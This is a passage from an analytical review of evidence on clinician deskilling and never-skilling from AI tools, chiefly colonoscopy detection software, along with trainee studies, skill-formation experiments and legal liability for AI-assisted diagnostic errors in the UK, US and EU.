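Endoscopists also vary in how much they rely on AI. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, mid-career ones treated the software as a safety net, and most late-career ones found it distracting and stopped using it. The sample is tiny, but the findings make the Polish result more puzzling, because very experienced doctors would seem the least likely to depend on AI so quickly. The Polish endoscopists couldn't choose when the software was on, though, which may have led them to use it more.

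### Three years of AI at a Japanese hospital

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half its examination rooms, so endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They classed endoscopists as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate (ADR) before AI was at least 25%, and as low detectors otherwise.

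They then used cumulative-sum charts to follow each group's results over three years, a much longer period than the Polish study covered. In the rooms without AI, high detectors improved and low detectors showed no significant change.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out deskilling, because endoscopists tend to improve with practice. If three years of experience would have raised their unassisted ADR by five percentage points and reliance on AI lowered it by three, the study would show a two-point improvement. Detecting the loss would have required a comparison group of endoscopists who gained the same experience without AI. The charts also don't include a margin of error for the change in unassisted ADR, so it is hard to say how large a decline the study could have missed.

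An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for an observational study at one centre, and the editorial notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline occurred mainly in less experienced endoscopists, when all the endoscopists in that study were experienced.

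Two British endoscopists raised a different concern about the Japanese data. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East pointed out that endoscopists found more serious growths without AI than with it. They suggested that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team gave the counts:

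| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,356 | 2,356 |
| Adenomas with severely abnormal cells | 72 | 79 |
| Invasive cancers | 16 | 31 |

The difference in adenomas is small. The reply gives rates of 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without it, but these don't fit the number of patients and seem to be percentages of all the growths that endoscopists found. If AI finds many more tiny growths, the percentage that are serious falls even if endoscopists find just as many serious ones. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so a distracting box would rarely make an endoscopist overlook one. Okumura's team therefore thinks it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching didn't capture. If Henry and East are right, though, the ADR could rise while patients become less safe, and no study of deskilling that relies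 on the ADR would detect it.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the AI away again. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. Instead of the ADR, the researchers used the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because they could record this without waiting for laboratory results. (Yuichi Mori, the second author, also worked on the Polish study.)

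| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI seems to have had little or no lasting effect on the inexperienced endoscopists' detection rates. Their average of 36.3% after the AI was removed suggests that they kept more than half of their improvement, but a change in who performed the procedures can explain nearly all of that gain. Three of the seven endoscopists, all with low initial detection rates, performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so those with high rates counted for more of the average. If every endoscopist had returned to exactly the same rate as before, the average would still have risen to 35.8%. The researchers' own analysis, which accounts for differences between endoscopists, also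 found practically no change.

This doesn't rule out deskilling in the inexperienced group either. They gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

The experienced group is a better comparison with the Polish endoscopists. After using AI, this group's odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. Their starting rate was 28.3%, so the later rate could be anywhere from about 23.1% to 30.7%, and the trial can't rule out a fall of five percentage points. It also found no benefit from AI in this group, perhaps because the experienced endoscopists paid little attention to it, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

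### How far the three studies disagree

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When they worked without AI | On alternate dates, in the first months of use | In rooms without AI, over three years | After clinics had removed it |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| Measure | ADR | ADR | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
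| Change in odds of detection without AI | 31% lower (11% to 47% lower) | No decline on cumulative-sum charts | Experienced: 7% lower (24% lower to 12% higher); inexperienced: 3% higher (21% lower to 34% higher) |

The Polish and Norwegian results can be compatible, because their margins of error overlap. If AI exposure reduced the odds of detection by 20% in experienced endoscopists, both studies could easily have got the results they did. A reduction of that size would lower an ADR of 28% to about 24%. If AI exposure had no effect, the Norwegian and Japanese results would fit well, but the Polish decline would need another cause.

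The studies also tested different conditions. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would fit a lapse in effort better than a loss of ability. But a similar mix of days with and without AI did no visible harm in Japan.

The choice of measure could matter too. AI mainly helps endoscopists find very small adenomas, so those may be the ones they stop looking for. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial ignored polyps under 5 mm and could have missed such a decline. The Polish study's ADR, like most, excludes sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and hard to see but can become cancerous. Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing in the same exchange of letters as van de Sande and colleagues,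 argue that AI does little to help endoscopists find these lesions. Budzyń and colleagues replied that deskilling could be worse for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They also described their own study as hypothesis-generating, which also describes the evidence so far.

### The benefit at scale

Any loss of unassisted skill has to be weighed against the benefit of AI while it is in use. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients that found an ADR of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Results in ordinary practice have been less consistent. The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe* describes an analysis of non-randomised studies that found no improvement in the ADR, and a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found none either. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports a similar result from a randomised trial among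 experienced gastroenterologists in German private practices. That trial had only 914 patients, according to ReachMD, so it could have missed a small benefit.

The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), covered about 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. Forty-two randomly selected facilities received AI devices, while 97 others continued without them.

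| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ADR at facilities that received AI | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| ADR at facilities without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The ADR rose by 4.2 percentage points at the first group of facilities and fell by 0.7 at the others, so the benefit was about 5 points. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that even endoscopists whose ADR was already above 65% improved. This is good evidence that AI can help experienced doctors in routine care, though they did not find more sessile serrated lesions.

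The veterans' study doesn't measure unassisted skill, because the researchers had no record of whether the AI was on during each colonoscopy. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance procedures. If the endoscopists used it in 85% of all colonoscopies and had an ADR of 57% in those, their ADR in the other 15% could have fallen nearly eight points, from 50.7% to 43%, while the overall rate still rose to 54.9%. The unassisted rate might equally have stayed the same or risen.

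It is also unclear how much of the additional detection prevents cancer. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that the additional adenomas were mostly tiny and that AI did not increase the detection of advanced ones. In the larger meta-analysis, detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes US records in which cancers between colonoscopies were nearly half as common as in earlier practice. But that analysis compared two periods rather than patients with and without AI, so other improvements in colonoscopy could explain the difference. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it. ACCEPT,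 the project that included the four Polish centres, is meant to test whether it does.

### Do deskilled control groups exaggerate the benefit?

Budzyń and colleagues drew a further conclusion that could affect nearly every trial of AI in colonoscopy. In many such trials, the same endoscopists examine some patients with AI and others without it. If using AI makes them worse on the patients without it, the control group no longer represents ordinary care:

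*apparent benefit = true benefit + decline in the control group*

After the Polish centres introduced AI, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so AI seems to raise the ADR by 2.9 percentage points. Before that, the ADR was 28.4%. If AI caused the entire six-point decline in unassisted detection, its true effect was to lower the ADR by 3.1 points. In that case, a trial that began after the centres had introduced AI would have reported a benefit even though AI had lowered detection overall.

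The logic is sound, but the size of the problem depends on how much of the Polish decline AI caused. If a change in patients caused half of it, the ADR before AI would have been about 25.4% with the later patients. AI would then have had no effect on detection when it was on, and reduced detection by three points when it was off. If a change in patients caused all of the decline, the 2.9-point benefit would be real.

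Zhou argues that one can't apply the deskilling explanation to earlier trials without checking whether the endoscopists in their control groups had used AI. Researchers could also look at when the benefit appeared. If deskilling explains the benefit, the two groups should start with similar ADRs and diverge as the control group's ADR falls. If AI really helps, the group with AI should have a higher ADR from the beginning.

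The veterans' study provides the best evidence against contamination as a general explanation. Its control facilities had no AI devices, so using AI at work could not have reduced their endoscopists' skill, yet the facilities with AI still improved by about five points more. The randomised trials in Zhou's meta-analysis found a difference of eight points. Contaminated control groups may explain some of the gap between these results, but so may many other things, such as endoscopists in the veterans' study leaving the AI off in some procedures. The benefit is therefore probably real, though trials may overstate it.

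### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists work with and without AI in random order. These would help, but a group that never uses AI is just as important, because without one researchers can't separate deskilling from practice, seasonal changes or a new mix of patients. A health system that is about to buy AI could create such a group by introducing it in stages:

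1. For three months, every clinic works without AI and records its ADR, its detection of sessile serrated lesions and its withdrawal times.
2. The researchers randomly choose half of the clinics to start using AI. The others wait a year.
3. In the clinics with AI, the software switches off on randomly chosen days after patients have booked, so neither doctors nor patients can choose who gets it. The researchers compare the ADR on those days with the ADR in the waiting clinics over the same period.
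4. Every few months, all the endoscopists watch recorded colonoscopies and press a button when they see a polyp. The recordings contain polyps that experts have already identified, and the endoscopists know it is a test.
5. At the end of the year, the first group of clinics works without AI for two months to see whether any decline disappears.

The video test is meant to separate ability from effort. Endoscopists who know they are being tested will probably concentrate, so a fall in their scores would suggest that their ability to spot abnormalities has declined.

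| ADR without AI, compared with the waiting clinics | Video test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Unchanged | Less effort, or different search habits |
| Lower | Lower | Lost ability |
| The same, but both have fallen | Unchanged | Different patients or heavier workload |
| The same, and neither has fallen | Unchanged | No meaningful deskilling within a year |

A second endoscopist could also re-examine a sample of consenting patients immediately and count the adenomas the first missed. This would be expensive, and unpleasant for the patients, but the share of adenomas missed depends much less than the ADR on how many adenomas the patients have.

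The trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unassisted ADR from 30% to 27%, it would need about 3,500 colonoscopies without AI in each group, and probably more, because results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar. That is too many for four clinics, but a national health system could manage it. The veterans' system performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, so turning the AI off on one day in 20 would provide roughly 12,000 unassisted procedures. However, the system has since decided to buy AI for all its facilities, which makes it harder to find endoscopists there who have never used it.

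Some patients would be examined without AI during the trial. If the veterans' results apply, endoscopists would find adenomas in about 5 fewer of every 100 of these patients, though many of the missed adenomas would be tiny. This seems acceptable while AI's long-term benefit remains uncertain. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against AI in colonoscopy because it had so little evidence on whether the technology prevents cancer.

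## Trainees who learn with AI

The Polish endoscopists had done thousands of colonoscopies before they used AI. A trainee who learns with AI may never become able to work without it, a problem called never-skilling. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* that warns of this but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence from medical training. The few studies that tested medical trainees without AI after they had trained with it found no harm, but they were small. Experiments with programmers and with simple arithmetic give more reason for concern, mainly about people who let the AI do the task for them.

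### How people gain and lose a skill

A trainee learns to read chest X-rays by deciding what an image shows, finding out whether she was right, and trying again on the next one. When software takes over the task, clinicians lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation (the process that makes a new skill stable), according to *Ontological deskilling*.

Skills also fade without use. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

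Macnamara and colleagues (2024) argued in a theoretical paper that AI can hide these losses from the people affected. Suppose a new trainee finds 60% of fractures on her own and 90% with AI. After a year of working with AI, she still finds 90% with it but only 65% on her own. A year of unassisted practice would have brought her to 80%. She and her supervisor see only the 90%, so neither has reason to suspect that she has learned less than she could have.

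In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No comparison group reread the images without AI, so the second look alone may have made them more confident.

Never-skilling can affect senior doctors too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may still be a beginner with a particular disease. If she asks a chatbot every time she suspects that disease, she may not develop expertise in it.

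### Which clinical skills are likely to fade fastest

No study appears to have compared how quickly different clinical skills fade when doctors use AI. A skill is probably most at risk if the software does nearly all of it and clinicians seldom learn of their mistakes. Spotting subtle abnormalities on scans fits this description, because a missed tumour may go undiscovered for years. Drawing up a list of possible diagnoses may be the next most vulnerable skill, since a chatbot can do it in seconds. Steering an endoscope or examining an abdomen should last longer, because clinicians still do these things themselves every day.

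Trainees who usually work with AI get especially little practice at spotting rare findings on their own. If a trainee reads 2,000 chest X-rays a year and 1% show a collapsed lung, she sees 20 cases. If she works without AI on only one day in ten, she reads about two of those cases unassisted.

### Trainees tested with the AI on

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, asked eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, to rate the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays from 0 to 18. Each resident rated 50 images without AI, 50 with the AI's rating available on request, and 50 with it always visible. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's rating 70% of the time. AI reduced their errors and increased their agreement with each other, from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with the rating always visible, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

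When the AI's rating was off by two to three points, the residents' errors grew almost in step with the AI's. When it was off by more than three points, they largely stopped following it, but their average error was still nearly three points, more than the two that experts considered acceptable. These results are better understood as a test of automation bias than as evidence of "resilience to deskilling", the term Savardi and colleagues use. The study can't show whether the residents gained or lost skill, because the researchers didn't test them without AI afterwards.

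Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, studied how wrong explanations affect beginners. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions, in the style of the US medical licensing exam, to 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations. *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report on the trial, gives the results:

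| | No explanation | Correct AI explanation | Misleading AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Misleading explanations more than halved the students' scores, and both kinds of explanation made them more confident. But 21% is about what they would score by guessing on five-option questions, so most of them probably didn't know the material. More advanced trainees might be harder to mislead.

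Surprisingly, correct explanations hardly helped. With a misleading explanation, students chose the option it promoted on about 64% of questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong). With a correct explanation, they chose the right option on only 23%. Students who trusted whatever the AI wrote should have followed both kinds. Without an explanation, students chose the wrong options about as often as the right ones (20% and 21%), so the wrong options weren't more tempting to begin with. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to one answer, though both kinds were similar in length and format. The trial is therefore better evidence that wrong explanations mislead beginners than that correct ones don't help.

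The trial doesn't measure lasting harm either, because nobody retested the students later. Some may have remembered the false explanations as facts, which would be mis-skilling. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after seeing an AI's answer. Those who started with the weakest rankings benefited most, but students did not seem to reliably tell whether the AI's influence was good or bad.

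*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), contrasts Teng's trial with a more encouraging study by Xin and colleagues. That study followed 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision for 12 months. Those who engaged more with it later reported better AI literacy, which in turn was associated with better critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain why the two studies' results differ. This is possible, but the students rated themselves, and people who learn with AI may be poor judges of their own ability.

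### Trainees tested after the AI was removed

The most direct test of never-skilling comes from Kraków. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that six endoscopists each did without AI after training. Three had trained with AI and three without it, and each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies.

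| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesions found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Advanced adenomas found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Typical withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the colon more thoroughly. The longer withdrawal time fits that explanation, although withdrawal time was missing from the records for 38% of procedures.

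However, the study in effect compares three endoscopists with three others, and nobody assigned them at random. Endoscopists' detection rates vary a lot. If they typically differ from the average by about five percentage points, two groups of three would differ by at least this much about one time in five, even if AI had no effect. The study is some evidence against severe never-skilling, but it can't establish that training with AI is better.

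Pedersen and colleagues had expected inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists to keep the improvement they made with AI, but found no clear lasting gain or loss.

AI has also helped trainees learn to stitch. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees used a surgical robot to close a wound in a kidney outside the body, and software showed some of them the path that an expert would follow. Those who saw the path outperformed the control group in tests without the guidance, including on six key measures in the final test. Trainees using this software still have to make every stitch themselves.

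The benefit of AI does not always last, though. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a pilot study with 44 students, those with a chatbot built for their course prepared better for class but did not remember significantly more later.

### Programmers learning a new library

Researchers outside medicine have run larger and better controlled experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

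The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, Lenharo reports. Those with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

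Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Twelve programmers who asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. Another twelve, who relied on it to write or debug their code, averaged about 33%. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. The researchers had also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some to let the AI do the work.

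### Giving up sooner on fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5 and another solved them without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The group that had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

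This experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% compared with 77%), and the difference in skipped problems could be due to chance. Again, the harm was concentrated among people who mainly asked for answers:

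| Use of the AI | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but reported no use | 37 | 89% | 7% |

All four groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but they may have differed in motivation. The 89% figure for people who ignored the AI suggests they did.

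The people who copied answers had missed practice on 11 problems, and some had probably got used to not trying. They also had little reason to persevere, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers. They would not have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, suggests that the problem isn't limited to arithmetic.

AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Earlier access to an assistant raised their scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 61% of the comparison group, and most of the gain remained a week later. Here too, people who asked for explanations benefited most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer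 had access to it.

### What carries over to medicine

The distinction between asking for answers and asking for explanations probably applies to medical students who use chatbots. A student who copies a chatbot's diagnosis gets little practice at diagnosis. The programmers' trouble finding errors is especially relevant because hospitals expect doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size in medical training. These experiments lasted about an hour or less, while medical training takes years. Supervisors, exams and patients whose condition may show that a diagnosis was wrong could correct a bad habit, but the longer period could also allow the habit to do more damage. No one has followed trainees for long enough to find out.

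Unlike a chatbot, detection software marks a suspected lesion whether or not the trainee asks. A trainee who waits for the mark learns little about searching, but if she searches first, she can see within seconds that she overlooked something, feedback she might otherwise never get. This could explain how AI helped the trainees in Kraków, if it did.

### Does it matter if clinicians lose a skill?

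In a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, according to Lenharo. Like the American Medical Association's survey, this one measured opinions rather than skill loss. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* similarly warns that frequent AI use in surveys of medical students is not evidence of dependence or poor reasoning.

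Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, is less worried. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), he recalls fearing that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, the tools had improved so much that surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. But Eric Poon of Duke Health says that clinicians still have to work when AI is unavailable, and that hospitals must decide which skills they need to keep.

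Chehade is right about a skill if the new tool also handles the emergencies the old skill was for and nobody needs the old skill to check the tool. A surgeon who has never done the open version of an operation can still see that the keyhole version is going badly, and she can call a colleague who has done the open one. But a radiologist who can't find tumours herself won't notice when the software misses one, so she won't know to call anyone. Chehade's account is also a recollection without data, and it omits any patients who had complications before the tools improved.

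Everyday software errors may be a stronger reason than outages for doctors to keep a diagnostic skill. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a disease and the software detects 900 of them. Skilled doctors would find 70 of the other 100, and doctors who have lost the skill would find 30, so 40 more patients would miss a timely diagnosis. If the software is also down for four days a year, about 11 patients with the disease would arrive during the outages. Skilled doctors would find 9 of them and the others perhaps 6, a difference of 3. If the software improved until it missed only 10 patients a year, the difference from everyday errors would drop from 40 patients to 4, and outages would matter almost as much.

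The case for letting a skill lapse therefore gets stronger as the software improves, but a hospital needs good evidence that the remaining errors are rare. People often compare worries about AI with the old fear that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic. Ong and colleagues note that this fear proved unfounded, but also that schools adapted to preserve core skills. The comparison is a reason to protect important skills rather than assume they will survive without effort.

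### How to protect trainees' skills

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' use of AI in patient care until they have basic competence, and then monitoring their skills over time. The *Nature Medicine* paper proposes a similar plan in which trainees would build competence without AI, then learn when to doubt it, and only then use it under supervision. Neither plan seems to have been tested in a trial. A complete ban could also deprive beginners of useful help, since research on learning suggests that guidance helps people most when they know little about a subject. Withholding tools that give the answer would make more sense than withholding tools that explain or correct.

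Another option is to have trainees answer before they see the AI's output, which at least guarantees some practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends a supervision method for residents, DEFT-AI, that requires this. The Brescia residents also preferred to consult the AI after forming their own view. Trials in qualified physicians have compared answering first with seeing the AI's output first, but they measured accuracy on the cases at hand, not whether the physicians kept their skills.

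Sessions without AI could also help protect trainees' skills, but nobody has randomly assigned trainees to have them or not. Experienced endoscopists in both Poland and Japan did some procedures without AI, but detection fell only in Poland, so it's unclear how much such sessions protect skills.

Simulation is most useful for rare emergencies, which a trainee may not see for months. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes pilot studies in which language models helped to create practice cases. The kidney-stitching study shows that trainees can keep a skill learned in simulation with AI, at least for the length of a course. Whether regular simulation prevents skill loss in doctors who use AI every day is still unknown.

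Some evidence supports combining AI with human teaching. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* describes a randomised trial with 45 first-year residents. Those who used the chatbot and met a senior doctor each week to correct its answers did better than those who used only the chatbot or only traditional materials. The meeting replaced an hour of private study, so extra study time doesn't explain the result. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a smaller trial of breast ultrasound training with 12 residents. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

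Periodic unassisted tests are the only way to find out whether the other measures work, though they don't protect skills directly. They need to be fairly long. A trainee who gets 40 of 50 cases right scores 80%, but her true ability could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so a hospital could easily miss a decline of ten percentage points. Pooling the results of 20 trainees would narrow the range to a few points either way. That is precise enough to show whether a training programme is producing weaker doctors than it used to, but it wouldn't identify which trainees need help.

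## Who answers for errors when clinicians rely on AI

The law generally treats clinical AI as a tool and makes the clinician who uses it responsible for catching its mistakes. Hospitals and developers can also be liable, but courts have hardly begun to decide how the three share responsibility. Expecting clinicians to catch AI's mistakes may become less realistic over time, because those who rely on AI may lose the vigilance and skill they need to check it.

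Suppose a hospital that uses AI in breast screening buys a new mammography machine in October, and the software starts giving lower risk scores to images that contain cancer. In March the software gives a woman's mammogram a low score and marks nothing, and the radiologist calls it normal. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and another radiologist sees a small tumour on her March images. The first radiologist could have spotted the tumour, the hospital could have retested the software on the new machine, and the developer could have warned its customers that a new machine may need a new threshold.

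### What the radiologist owed the patient

To win a negligence case in the United States or England, the woman has to show that the radiologist's care fell below the required standard and that this harmed her. The American standard varies by state, but is usually what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the same situation. English courts consider whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did (the *Bolam* test). Under a later case, *Bolitho*, a judge can reject that opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis. In the EU, each country has its own negligence law. The European Commission proposed common rules on fault in AI cases in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

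Blaming the software is not a defence in itself. *Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that UK medical defence organisations tell doctors to treat AI as "just another tool". A patient can't sue the software, because it isn't a legal person. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that, for the same reason, a hospital can't be vicariously liable for software as it can for an employee.

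The fullest guidance on English law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts on new technology. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies it to medicine. A radiologist may be found negligent if she doesn't understand the software well enough or doesn't properly check its output. But if she reasonably relied on software that was wrong, she can argue that she wasn't negligent.

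The claim against the radiologist therefore depends mostly on how visible the tumour was. If any competent radiologist would have seen it, the low score is a poor excuse. It is harder to blame her for not noticing the drift, because a single wrong low score looks the same as a correct one.

### What the hospital owed

An English hospital has a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible for a patient's treatment even when it relies on an outside supplier. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that uses a defective diagnostic tool. According to Mills & Reeve, another law firm, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. The patient would still have to show that somebody was careless. The hospital is also vicariously liable if a radiologist it employs was negligent.

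The woman's best argument may be that the hospital failed to retest the software. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* argues that even if doctors can't be expected to assess a tool's safety, someone in the hospital's procurement team must owe patients a duty to do so and to keep monitoring the tool. In *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, considers claims far more likely against the NHS organisation than against the developer. It advises hospitals to have contracts that let them recover the money.

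American hospitals are also liable for their employees' negligence, but many radiologists work for independent groups, which can complicate a claim against the hospital. In many states, hospitals themselves have a separate duty to provide safe equipment and supervise care. A hospital that knew about the new machine and tested nothing would be vulnerable to a claim under that rule. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to monitor such software from 2028.

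### What the developer owed

The woman could sue the developer for negligence, such as failing to warn hospitals about new machines. A product liability claim may be easier, because she would have to prove that the product was defective but not that the developer was careless.

In England, this route may not be available, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 fits physical goods better than software. Clyde & Co suggest that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, but a chatbot may not. The woman might therefore win her claim if the mammography software came built into the machine, but could lose it if the hospital bought the same software separately. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the definition of a product.

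The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), now counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

The directive also covers drift better than the old law did. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect arose because it failed to provide an update that was necessary for safety and within its control. A developer that knew its threshold was wrong for the new machine and did nothing would have trouble defending itself by arguing that the software worked when it was sold. If technical complexity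 makes a defect too hard for the patient to prove, a court can presume the defect once she has shown that it is likely.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). But the 1985 rules continue to govern products marketed before that date (The Art of Service, *EU Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853)*), so much of the software hospitals already use may stay under them.

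In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A medical device manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC (2026) that he suspects software companies will be in a better position to "immunize themselves from liability".

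### Whether the error caused the harm

Even if someone was careless, the woman has to prove that proper care would probably have led to a better result. She must first show that a careful reader would have found the tumour. In the NHS study of mammogram readers, those working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed. If her tumour was typical of these, she could show this.

The second step is often harder. Suppose prompt treatment would have given her a 42% chance of long-term survival and the delay reduced it to 25%. An English court would find that she would probably have died anyway and award nothing for the lost chance, as the House of Lords decided on similar figures in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

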